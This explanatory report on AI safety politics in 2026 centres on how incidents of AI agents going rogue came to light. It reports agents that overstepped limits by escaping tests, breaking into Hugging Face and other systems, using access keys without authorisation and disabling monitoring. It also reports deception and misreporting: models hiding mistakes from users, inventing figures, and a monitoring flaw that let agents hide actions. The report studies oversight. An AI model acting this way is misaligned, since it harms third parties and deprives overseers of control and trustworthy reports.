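Daily Sabah reports that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, has made arguments similar to Sacks'. Both men have interests of their own, since Sacks is a venture capitalist and LeCun left Meta to start a company betting on a different kind of AI.

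Another group of critics thinks the companies are warning about the wrong things. Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded the AI Now Institute and now runs the messaging app Signal, argues that the real danger is already here, in job losses, surveillance and the concentration of power. AI Now has long taken a similar position. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said in *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026) that talk of existential risk was again drawing attention away from dangers such as the military use of AI, which already kills people.

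This argument depends partly on whether worrying about one danger makes people worry less about another. In survey experiments published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. This is good evidence about the public, but it doesn't settle whether concern about catastrophe leads legislators and funders, who have limited time and money, to neglect present harms.

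Others think the warnings are advertising. Anthropic and OpenAI announced in early June 2026 that they had filed preliminary applications to go public. Gary Marcus told Daily Sabah that their talk of a slowdown "comes off to me as pre-IPO marketing", meant to calm a public backlash. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at PitchBook, told the Associated Press that the companies were using safety to protect their position, which makes them look like the safest bet for investors. Daniel Kokotajlo takes the danger very seriously, but he thinks the companies' talk is a way to "dissipate and redirect" the political will to act on it.

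The share sales could explain why the warnings became so prominent in 2026, but not why they began. OpenAI called in 2023 for an international agency that could limit the growth of AI's abilities, and Anthropic says it has asked for regulation for several years. OpenAI also pointed out that it had paused training of its most advanced models. That costs more money than making a speech, though a short pause may cost little if it reassures investors.

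A company can believe its own warning and also profit from it. Its motives are a reason to check its claims about its precautions, but they don't show whether its models are dangerous. The same reasoning applies to people who dismiss the danger. Jensen Huang, for example, complained of excessive alarmism and runs Nvidia, which sells most AI chips.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025, OpenAI demanded documents from at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). The Verge's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (2025) lists the San Francisco Foundation, Encode, Ekō and the Future of Life Institute among them. The Midas Project also received a subpoena. All the demands were part of OpenAI's legal dispute with Elon Musk.

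Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, made the matter public that October. He wrote that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home at dinnertime with a subpoena. Encode, which had three full-time employees, was supporting SB 53 at the time. Calvin believed that OpenAI was using the Musk case as a pretext to intimidate critics, and said that Musk had never funded Encode or spoken to it.

Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15* reproduces posts in which Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, explained the subpoena. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side, and Kwon said OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was funding or coordinating such efforts. He called the subpoena a routine step, denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53, and said that deputies often work part-time delivering legal papers. OpenAI had some reason to look for links to Musk. It has accused him of running a smear campaign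 against it, and he had funded the Future of Life Institute in its early years.

Kwon published the subpoena to Encode, so readers can compare these reasons with its text. Six of its nine requests concern Musk, people or groups that OpenAI suspected of working with him, or bids for the company. The other three go beyond this and ask for the identity of all Encode's funders, all documents about OpenAI's governance, and all documents about SB 53 "or its potential impact on OpenAI". Kwon replied that lawyers normally start with broad wording and then negotiate. That may explain the request, but Calvin says OpenAI never answered his objection to it.

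Michael Page, a lawyer who once worked at OpenAI, wrote that Encode's court brief already included information about its funding, and that the Midas Project, Ekō and another recipient hadn't filed briefs in the Musk case. All the recipients he knew of had campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring. Page disclosed that he had worked with several of them, but anyone can check his claims about the briefs in the court record.

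The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, also dissented, writing that "this doesn't seem great". But he thought OpenAI had good reason to defend itself against Musk.

OpenAI won the Musk case in 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Must Produce Testimony From Musk Case in Copyright Suits*, 2026), but that doesn't show that the nonprofits were working for Musk. The evidence doesn't settle whether OpenAI meant to intimidate them. Still, a small group has to pay lawyers even to refuse such demands. The demands also covered conversations with former OpenAI employees, and people who speak to a watchdog in confidence will probably be more careful if the company can ask a court for their messages.

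### Covert influence on the debate

Some participants in the debate misrepresent who they are. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (10 June 2026) described two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, that the company had banned. One group produced comments and cartoons that blamed AI data centres for higher electricity bills, and fake accounts posted them on X. OpenAI attributed this to staff at a private Chinese technology company that worked for provincial governments. The other group attacked American tariffs and technology policy. OpenAI linked it to a network of X accounts that falsely claimed someone had stolen their ChatGPT data.

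OpenAI based its attribution on clues such as prompts in Chinese, software that hid the users' location, and work reports that the users had asked ChatGPT to edit. Outsiders can't see most of this evidence, so they largely have to rely on OpenAI's account. Some of the accounts on X were visible to anyone, and X appears to have suspended a group of them independently. This supports the claim that they were fake, but not the claim about who ran them.

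The company put the activity in the lowest category on a scale that rates the effect of influence operations, and found little or no engagement with most posts. At an OpenAI (2026) event two weeks later, one of its investigators, Albert Zhang, said some posts had about three views, and joked that these were probably from himself, his colleague and the operator. He also said Americans had been criticising data centres long before the operation began.

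OpenAI needs data centres, so it gains if people associate opposition to them with Beijing. Nickel, Khorram and Wendler (2026), in *OpenAI says China launched influence campaign to shape US attitudes*, expected OpenAI's report on the campaign to fuel claims by Republicans and supporters of AI that foreigners were meddling in the debate. Five days after the report came out, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, used it in *China-Linked Technology Companies Target U.S. AI Companies and Data Centers* (2026) to argue that some nations will use deception to stop their rivals from building AI. The report is evidence of what the operators were trying to do, but not that they changed anyone's mind or that any particular critic of data centres is working for China.

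### Using an advocate's evidence

Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group, runs the website AI Money Watch, which tracks election spending by the super PAC Leading the Future. In an announcement reported by Common Dreams, the group promised to show which candidates the super PAC "is buying". The website draws on Federal Election Commission filings, so readers can check a payment in those filings without having to trust Demand Progress.

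The filings can show how much Leading the Future spent on advertisements for a candidate, but not that it bought the candidate's support. A super PAC isn't allowed to give money to a candidate's campaign, and it may have chosen someone who already agreed with it. Testing whether the spending bought support would require comparing what the candidate said about AI beforehand with how they vote afterwards, and the members elected in November 2026 haven't taken their seats yet.

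A reader should also look for what the advocate left out. A website about Leading the Future won't show what Public First spent on the other side. The newsletter Citation Needed has its own tracker, but its figures and Demand Progress's both come from FEC filings.

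## How incidents inside the companies become known

There is no public record of the incidents in which frontier developers lose control of their own AI agents, because the incident reports that California requires are confidential. In 2026, agents from several companies accessed outside computer systems without authorisation, mostly during tests or training. The public learned of these incidents from a victim, outside researchers, the press and the companies themselves, between a few days and several months later.

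### Who spoke first, and how late

The best-known incident came in July, when OpenAI agents escaped from a security test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI's agents also obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June. An incident involving the portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, became known in September. OpenAI agents also wrote roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki for software developers. On 20 September, another OpenAI agent escaped its isolated environment during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot.

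Anthropic said on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. A Google incident from May became public in September, after a press report. Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI also reported incidents months after they happened, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

| Incident | Date of event | Company knew | Public knew | Days from event to public | Who spoke first |
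|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 9–13 July | 20 July | 16 July | 3 to 7 | The victim |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | June | Unclear | September | 63 to 121 | Unclear |
| German wiki (OpenAI) | Unclear | Before September | 4 September | Unclear, probably weeks | Outside researchers |
| Training run (OpenAI) | 20 September | 20 September | By 25 September | 5 at most | OpenAI |
| Tests that reached three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | Unclear | 30 July | 91 to 120 for the earliest | Anthropic |
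| Google's incident | May | Unclear | September | 93 to 152 | The press |

Where only the month of a date is known, the table gives the shortest and longest possible delays. For the Medicare portal, the shortest runs from 30 June to 1 September and the longest from 1 June to 30 September.

Each delay has two parts, the time a company takes to notice an incident and the time it then takes to tell anyone. OpenAI was slow to notice the attack on Hugging Face but quick to disclose it. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents had carried out the attack, but according to OpenAI's technical report, the company didn't discover that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack ended. It announced the incident the next day. California alleges that OpenAI had also ignored or missed warning signs in the weeks before. If those signs were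 in records that nobody had read, the date on which OpenAI knew depends on whether having the records counts as knowing.

Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reconstructed the wiki's deleted pages and published a report on 4 September, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it hadn't disclosed the incident. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes the company as saying it had considered the incident similar to cases it had already shared, which were early signs of agents using the internet in unintended ways. TechRadar cut that sentence short and reported that OpenAI had called the incident similar to the Hugging Face breach, which made the company's explanation for not disclosing it sound more like an admission of wrongdoing.

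OpenAI was fastest with the September training run. It detected the agent's behaviour within minutes and had reported it by 25 September, according to the Press Trust of India. But IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports, citing the state's complaint, that the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened.

Hugging Face and the Nightingale Collective could report first because the agents had left traces on systems that OpenAI didn't control. Hugging Face could reconstruct about 17,600 of the agents' actions, and the researchers could work from the wiki's edit history. Outsiders have no such evidence when agents stay within a developer's network. California alleges that OpenAI's agents also compromised the company's own infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems, and no outside victim could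 have reported that.

These six cases show that a company can learn from the victim that its own agents carried out an attack, and that it can know about an incident without telling the public. There are far too few cases to rank the companies by candour or to tell whether delays are getting shorter. Four of the six are OpenAI's, which could be because it had more incidents, faced more scrutiny or reported more. An average delay would be misleadingly low because it would leave out every incident that is still secret.

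### OpenAI's six reports

On 16 September, eleven days after acknowledging the wiki incident, the company published a procedure for disclosing such cases, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. With it came reports on six kinds of behaviour that it hadn't previously disclosed. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* and Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* summarise them:

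- An unreleased model inserted stray instructions into 27 of the summaries it used to continue its own work.
- During training, GPT-5.6 Sol left itself instructions to hide mistakes from users.
- A model looking for earnings figures used an access key without authorisation, then invented the figures.
- Models uploaded files to the internet without permission, in one case to have a source to cite.
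- Models in separate training runs exchanged messages.
- Agents working on a spreadsheet together shared it through a public website, although they were supposed to use only local files.

None of these incidents is comparable to the attack on Hugging Face, but some are more worrying than they look. OpenAI said models often followed the instructions to hide mistakes, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*.

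For some of the reports, it is possible to separate the time OpenAI took to notice from the time it took to publish.

| Behaviour | Date of event | OpenAI found it | Days to find | Further days to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stray instructions in summaries | 18 July 2026 | 9 August 2026 | 22 | 38 |
| Unauthorised access key | 15 May 2026 | 25 May 2026 | 10 | 114 |
| File uploaded to serve as a source | October 2025 | 25 May 2026 | 206 to 236 | 114 |

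The Indian Express gives the month of an upload, and Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives the date one was discovered. The last row assumes these are the same upload. If they are, OpenAI took around seven months to notice it. OpenAI said the six reports covered behaviour it had observed in the last six months, which can include an event from October 2025 only if OpenAI was counting from when it noticed the behaviour rather than when it happened.

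OpenAI admitted that its disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", and that after discovering a case it had often waited until it could combine several in one report or include them in a new model's system card. The new framework is meant to end this. Any employee can flag a case, and senior safety and alignment staff decide whether to investigate it. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. If those periods had been counted from discovery, the report on the stray instructions would have been due by 17 August or, at the latest, 25 August.

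Complex cases have no fixed deadline, especially those that involve other organisations. OpenAI said that the Hugging Face attack would have been one of them, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). It is reasonable to allow more time for such a case, since the victim may need to repair its systems before anyone publishes the details. But the exception leaves the incidents that matter most to outsiders without a deadline. A deadline also doesn't cover the months before anyone at the company notices an incident.

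The framework is wider than California's SB 53 in one respect, because an incident can qualify without causing harm or being part of a pattern. OpenAI also promised to publish reports before it had fully fixed the behaviour. But the framework is voluntary, and OpenAI's staff decide which cases to publish. The company says it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers and regulators. Until it does, outsiders can't tell whether a month with few reports had few incidents or whether staff judged few of them worth publishing.

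OpenAI warned readers not to treat the six reports as a guide to how often its models misbehave, though one of them does include a rate. Mediafax reported that OpenAI detected instructions to hide mistakes or similar behaviour in 2.15% of the GPT-5.6 Sol summaries it monitored during training and 0.27% of the GPT-6 Astra summaries. The fall is encouraging if the monitoring worked equally well on both models, but it could also have occurred because Astra was better at disguising such instructions. OpenAI has said that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor.

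### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls, OpenAI Group PBC, in San Francisco. It was the first lawsuit by a state over the cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public by claiming to test them under strict control. Bonta calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable".

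The state brings two claims, neither directly under SB 53. One is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning it endangers a community or a large number of people.

California wants a court order that would make OpenAI change how it tests models, and it wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the total would be:

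80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

That is a trivial sum for OpenAI. A court could reach a far larger one by counting violations differently, for example by the number of customers who saw a misleading statement. Even so, the order to change its testing would probably affect OpenAI more than the penalties would.

Most news reports repeated Bonta's statement that the Hugging Face attack was "only one of 80 known incidents". The number comes from OpenAI, which, according to the complaint, recently told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI disclosed this privately to an investigator, and the other side in a lawsuit published it. I find the number more credible than most self-reports because OpenAI had nothing to gain from making it large.

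It is much less clear what the number includes. "Lost control during testing" could describe an attack on another company or a model uploading a file it shouldn't have. Bonta shortened this to "incidents". IBTimes UK then wrote that his office described the breach as one of at least 80 "cyber incidents", but added that this didn't mean 80 successful attacks. The state may not know how many were serious. It complains that OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all the incidents and answered its subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted messages.

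The complaint also says that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 such incidents by the time of the lawsuit, according to IBTimes UK. If both figures use the same definition, the public had heard of at most about a third of the incidents on OpenAI's own list. In that case, most of them had no disclosure delay to measure, because OpenAI hadn't disclosed them yet.

In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit seemed to single out OpenAI for a problem that every big AI developer had found. He said the company had worked hard and openly to deal with the problem by publishing technical and independent reports, strengthening its safeguards and creating the reporting framework. Other developers have had incidents, but that doesn't answer the charge that OpenAI misled people about its precautions. In the statement, Pusateri also didn't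 dispute the count or explain why the state still lacked details of most of the incidents.

The allegations are unproven. No court had ruled on them by 17 November, according to IBTimes UK. Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* reported that Bonta repeated them in his weekly newsletter the following Sunday. If the case goes ahead, the state could use it to demand the internal records that its subpoenas didn't produce, and some could become public.

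### What incident databases count

Two public databases try to collect AI incidents of every kind, from car crashes to faked videos. A nonprofit runs the AI Incident Database. Anyone can submit a report, usually a link to a news article, and editors decide whether it describes a new incident or belongs with an existing one. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that relies more on software, which collects news articles, groups those that seem to be about the same event and classifies the result.

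The monitor separates incidents, in which AI has caused harm, from hazards, in which it plausibly could. One entry, OECD's *OpenAI Plans Biometric AI Social Network to Combat Bots, Raising Privacy Concerns*, concerns a product at an early stage of development, listed as a hazard because scanning people's faces or eyes might violate their privacy. The summary and the reason for the classification are both labelled "AI generated", and a notice states that the information doesn't represent the OECD's official views. The classification is defensible under the monitor's definitions, but a combined count of incidents and hazards gives a planned social network the same weight as the attack on Hugging Face.

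Because the entries come mostly from news, the totals depend on what journalists hear about and choose to cover. Suppose AI agents cause 100 incidents a year, and the press learns of 10 in the first year and 30 in the second. A database built on news would show incidents tripling, although only the reporting had changed. OpenAI's six reports could have a similar effect. They all came out on one day in September 2026, and Fried and Sabin (2026) called them new in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, but at least one event was from the previous October. A chart arranged by publication date would make OpenAI's models look worse in September because the company disclosed more that month.

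More specialised lists have the same weakness. For *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, the evaluator METR had an AI agent search public documents for individual incidents described in enough detail, excluding tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. Of the 24 it found this way, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic had described more of its incidents in detail, so these counts don't show that its agents misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's. A developer that described none would be missing from this part of the list.

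METR added two incidents that companies had shared with it anonymously, which a database built from news reports would have missed. It still couldn't rule out much more severe incidents that companies hadn't reported or hadn't caught. Incidents that companies hadn't caught would also be missing from their own records. In early October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The count of more than 80 incidents that OpenAI gave California may therefore be too low, even if the company reported every incident it knew about.

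## Evaluators and investigators whom the companies let in

Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's count of lost-control incidents without seeing the records behind it, and the same is true of most of what a developer does before it releases a model. A few evaluators have therefore agreed to give developers a say in what they examine and publish, in return for access to models, data and staff that other outsiders never see. As a result, the outsiders with the best evidence rely on the companies they are judging to provide it.

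Evidence from inside a company can change the conclusion. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it relied on its own tests, the model's written reasoning, and what OpenAI told it about the model's training and expected abilities. A year later, at Anthropic, METR had scores from unreleased models. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could still have argued that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. He thinks the internal scores rule that out.

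Deeper access also lets evaluators start earlier. Until recently, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, companies called in outside reviewers only after the main training, shortly before a launch. That is too late to notice a problem that arises during training or while staff are using the model. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR instead assessed whole companies, on a schedule independent of their releases. It examined whether AI agents inside them had the means, motive and opportunity to start running without anyone's knowledge or permission.

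Evaluators with access have published conclusions that must have been unwelcome to the companies that let them in. In its critical review of an Anthropic risk report in May, METR objected that the company's argument did not account for a substantial speed-up of AI research before the stage the company was watching for. By November, METR had found a speed-up inside Anthropic.

### The terms of access

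Some terms matter more than others for an evaluator's independence:

- who pays, both for people's time and for the computing power they use;
- who picks the question, since a company can answer every request honestly and still keep the worst subject off the list;
- which employees the evaluator may interview, and whether the company chooses them;
- who may remove material from the published version, and on what grounds;
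- whether the evaluator may tell readers what it asked for and didn't get.

Unless an evaluator has the right to report a company's refusals, readers can't tell whether the evaluator found nothing on a subject or the company withheld information about it.

OpenAI hosted two outside reviews in the summer of 2026 that differed on this point. In one, METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's agents, between 21 July and 11 August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters story, reports that OpenAI escorted both researchers and gave them devices that never left the building. They found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitoring system. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary in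 October. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what it had removed. OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

In the other review, an investigation of the Hugging Face attack, the researchers could describe the terms they worked under and say whether OpenAI had removed anything important.

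Anthropic's redactions to METR's November findings show how far this freedom extends. METR could tell readers how much was missing and warn them that they would have to trust its judgement more than is ideal, as Infobae reported. In the statement carried by ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. The second reason is a fair safety argument if the details would help rivals, but readers can't judge whether they would without seeing the redacted passages.

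### Six days at OpenAI

On 28 July 2026, METR published a proposal for investigating serious incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, companies would keep systematic records of misbehaving agents, and independent researchers would lead or closely review investigations of the worst cases. The investigators could run the models involved and analyse their training data to find out how the behaviour arose.

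The next day, METR agreed with OpenAI, on much narrower terms, to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out those terms in unusual detail. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is the Redwood Research scientist whose forecasts appeared earlier. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, but OpenAI invited them back twice to deal with gaps in the data, and they spent six days there in total, finishing on 16 August.

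Their agreement covered seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself contributed to the behaviour. It excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and whether its planned repairs were adequate. It therefore left out the search for causes that METR had called for a day earlier.

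OpenAI also set the dates that the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July. The Indian Express's *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI limited the investigation to a single week. The agreed period was longer, but that description fits the records the investigators saw, nearly all of which dated from 7 July or later. After 13 July, the agents compromised more of OpenAI's own infrastructure. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, told the newspaper that this was probably more important than the part his colleague had helped investigate.

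**The data** improved with each visit. At first, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of intrusion. A sample chosen that way could make the agents look more single-minded than they were. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them repeats, from agents that had used a shared message board during the period. The investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the activity on the board.

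The investigators corrected mistakes during the extra visits. Until the last visit, for example, they thought a term the agents kept using referred to a phase of a project, but it was another agent's name. If they had stopped after the planned two days, they would have published a less accurate account, and outsiders would not have known.

Three people could not have read all 1,300 or so transcripts. One million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which takes about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Many of the transcripts were several times longer, but even at a million tokens each, reading them all would take 65,000 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work for one person.

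The investigators had AI agents do most of the reading. The agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators checked what they could by hand, but they missed some errors for a while and expect that others remain. Wijk told The Indian Express that the AI analysis was "very credulous" and often swayed by the reasoning in the transcripts.

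The investigators didn't notice the model lying to them, but they weren't confident they would have caught it, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). Greenblatt saw no strong reason to suspect sabotage this time but expects that to change as models improve. Repeating part of the analysis with another developer's model would be a useful check, although the investigators could study these logs only at OpenAI's offices.

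**OpenAI paid no fee**, in line with METR's policy, but it provided free use of its models, which the investigators estimate was worth about $400,000, or nearly $70,000 a day. By the last visit, OpenAI had also raised the limit on how fast they could use the models to ten times what it was at the first. Few nonprofits could easily buy that much computing power, so even an evaluator that refuses payment can need the company's help.

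OpenAI could redact any non-public information apart from the general scope and terms. It allowed 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, so the investigators paraphrased others. Their findings open with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. In a footnote, the investigators acknowledge that they considered whether a harsh account would discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions. Few evaluators have been so open about this pressure, though readers can't tell which passages it changed.

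The investigation added a good deal to OpenAI's account. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had first reported that its agents broke into Hugging Face to steal the solutions to a test. The investigators concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. They also found that about 1,200 agents had cooperated, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and explained why agents joined in even after recognising that the attack was outside their task.

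OpenAI published its own 38-page report on the same day, covering the full two months of the incident but in less depth than METR's 91-page report. Agreement between the two reports isn't independent confirmation, because OpenAI drew partly on the investigators' work. The investigators didn't see OpenAI's report in advance, and checking its claims was outside their remit.

### From the pledges to the contracts

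Both leading developers promised evaluators more access on 12 September 2026. In an essay calling for the industry to slow down, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to having independent evaluators inside the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems. On 29 September, both companies signed the voluntary White House accord, which a company could satisfy with far less access than Altman had promised.

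OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. It presented them as support for its commitments under the accord and, as Mowshowitz noticed, didn't mention Altman's pledge. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* took the reference to the accord as an admission that political pressure had forced OpenAI to act, which is more than the sentence it quoted supports. Transluce's account of its agreement is dated 13 November, which suggests that the programme wasn't a reaction to the lawsuit California filed against OpenAI on the 16th.

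Anthropic's choice of the consulting firm Accenture raised a different objection. The two companies already did other business together, and in December 2025 they had announced a partnership to train about 30,000 Accenture employees to use Claude. A firm that earns money by helping clients adopt a developer's products has a reason to stay on good terms with that developer, even if the people doing the evaluation are careful and honest. McCandlish has said that METR's work on acceleration at Anthropic was separate from the embedded evaluators in Amodei's pledge, so that work doesn't resolve this objection.

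The terms of OpenAI's four agreements vary a great deal, and Apollo and Transluce have explained theirs most fully.

| Evaluator | Duration | Scope | Access to staff | Redaction and publication | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Four months, with a team of six | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Employees whom OpenAI has authorised; Apollo can suggest others | Two reports; OpenAI may ask to remove confidential material, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Unclear |
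| METR | Unclear | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a further assessment of monitoring, agreed provisionally | Unclear | Unclear | No fee, under METR's general policy |
| Transluce | Six weeks from early December | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | Pre-approved researchers, according to Mother Jones | OpenAI may ask to remove non-public information; no published results on internal-only models | No fee; OpenAI covers computing costs, devices and workspace |
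| Goodfire | Unclear | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Will publish some findings as the work goes on | Unclear |

Apollo will test four claims: that training didn't reward subversion, that strong tests don't bring it out, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unflattering. Outsiders would find it hard to tell these motives apart, since damaging evidence about a model's training is usually also a trade secret.

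If Apollo needs OpenAI's attestation to publish an employee's statement and OpenAI refuses, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This gives OpenAI some reason to agree, but the company is still vouching for itself when it does.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is the clearest of the public accounts. Transluce can ask for more access during the six weeks, and will publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. It will also document its working conditions under a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. But it can't publish results on models that only OpenAI's staff use, which the public knows least about. Those results will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That board largely overlaps with the company's, so the committee will be better informed,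 but the public still won't have an outside check on these models.

METR can set its own priorities within the training run OpenAI has chosen. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

Goodfire's role is the least like an outside assessment. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence. Its work may well make models safer, but calling it a contractor would be more accurate than counting it as a fourth assessor.

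### Less than an employee sees

Critics immediately objected that this wasn't what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of Nightingale, which produced the report on OpenAI's agents and the German wiki, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. None had access to OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. She asked people to imagine being an employee who could talk only to approved colleagues and had no Slack.

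The rule about approved staff could keep Apollo's team from hearing serious concerns, and a list of documents wouldn't show this. If other employees approach the team, it has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, so they can't raise a concern in private. Staff also have a recent reason to be careful, because OpenAI had fired three safety researchers weeks earlier in a dispute over what they had shared with an outside organisation.

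The evaluators mostly agree with the critics about the facts. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Apollo calls its pilot an ambitious first step and argues that fully independent assessment requires employee-level access, including training data and logs that a company might prefer to hide. John Steidley of Palisade Research, a group that studies whether models resist being shut down, gives an example in TecnoAndroid. A model might pass such a test because its developer trained it to, and only someone with the training data can find out.

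Gaby Raila, an OpenAI spokesperson, replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that the company expects to deepen these relationships over time. OpenAI also told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and that there is a process for getting statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, wrote that the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use".

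The lack of standards explains why the first agreements are cautious, but Altman knew there were no standards when he made his promise, and OpenAI has fallen short of it. The agreements are still a large improvement on what evaluators had a year earlier, because Apollo can now examine training data and query unfinished versions of a model.

Companies have real reasons to limit evaluators' access. According to The Straits Times, they fear that evaluators could take secrets to rivals, and METR was still working inside Anthropic in late October, less than three weeks before OpenAI announced its agreement with METR. "Employee-level" access is also an imprecise standard. During the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI had shut its own researchers out of the main model involved, so ordinary employee access wouldn't have let the investigators query it. METR's October proposal is more useful because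 it specifies which employees to compare with. In it, METR asks for the code and infrastructure access that "an employee studying similar questions would typically have".

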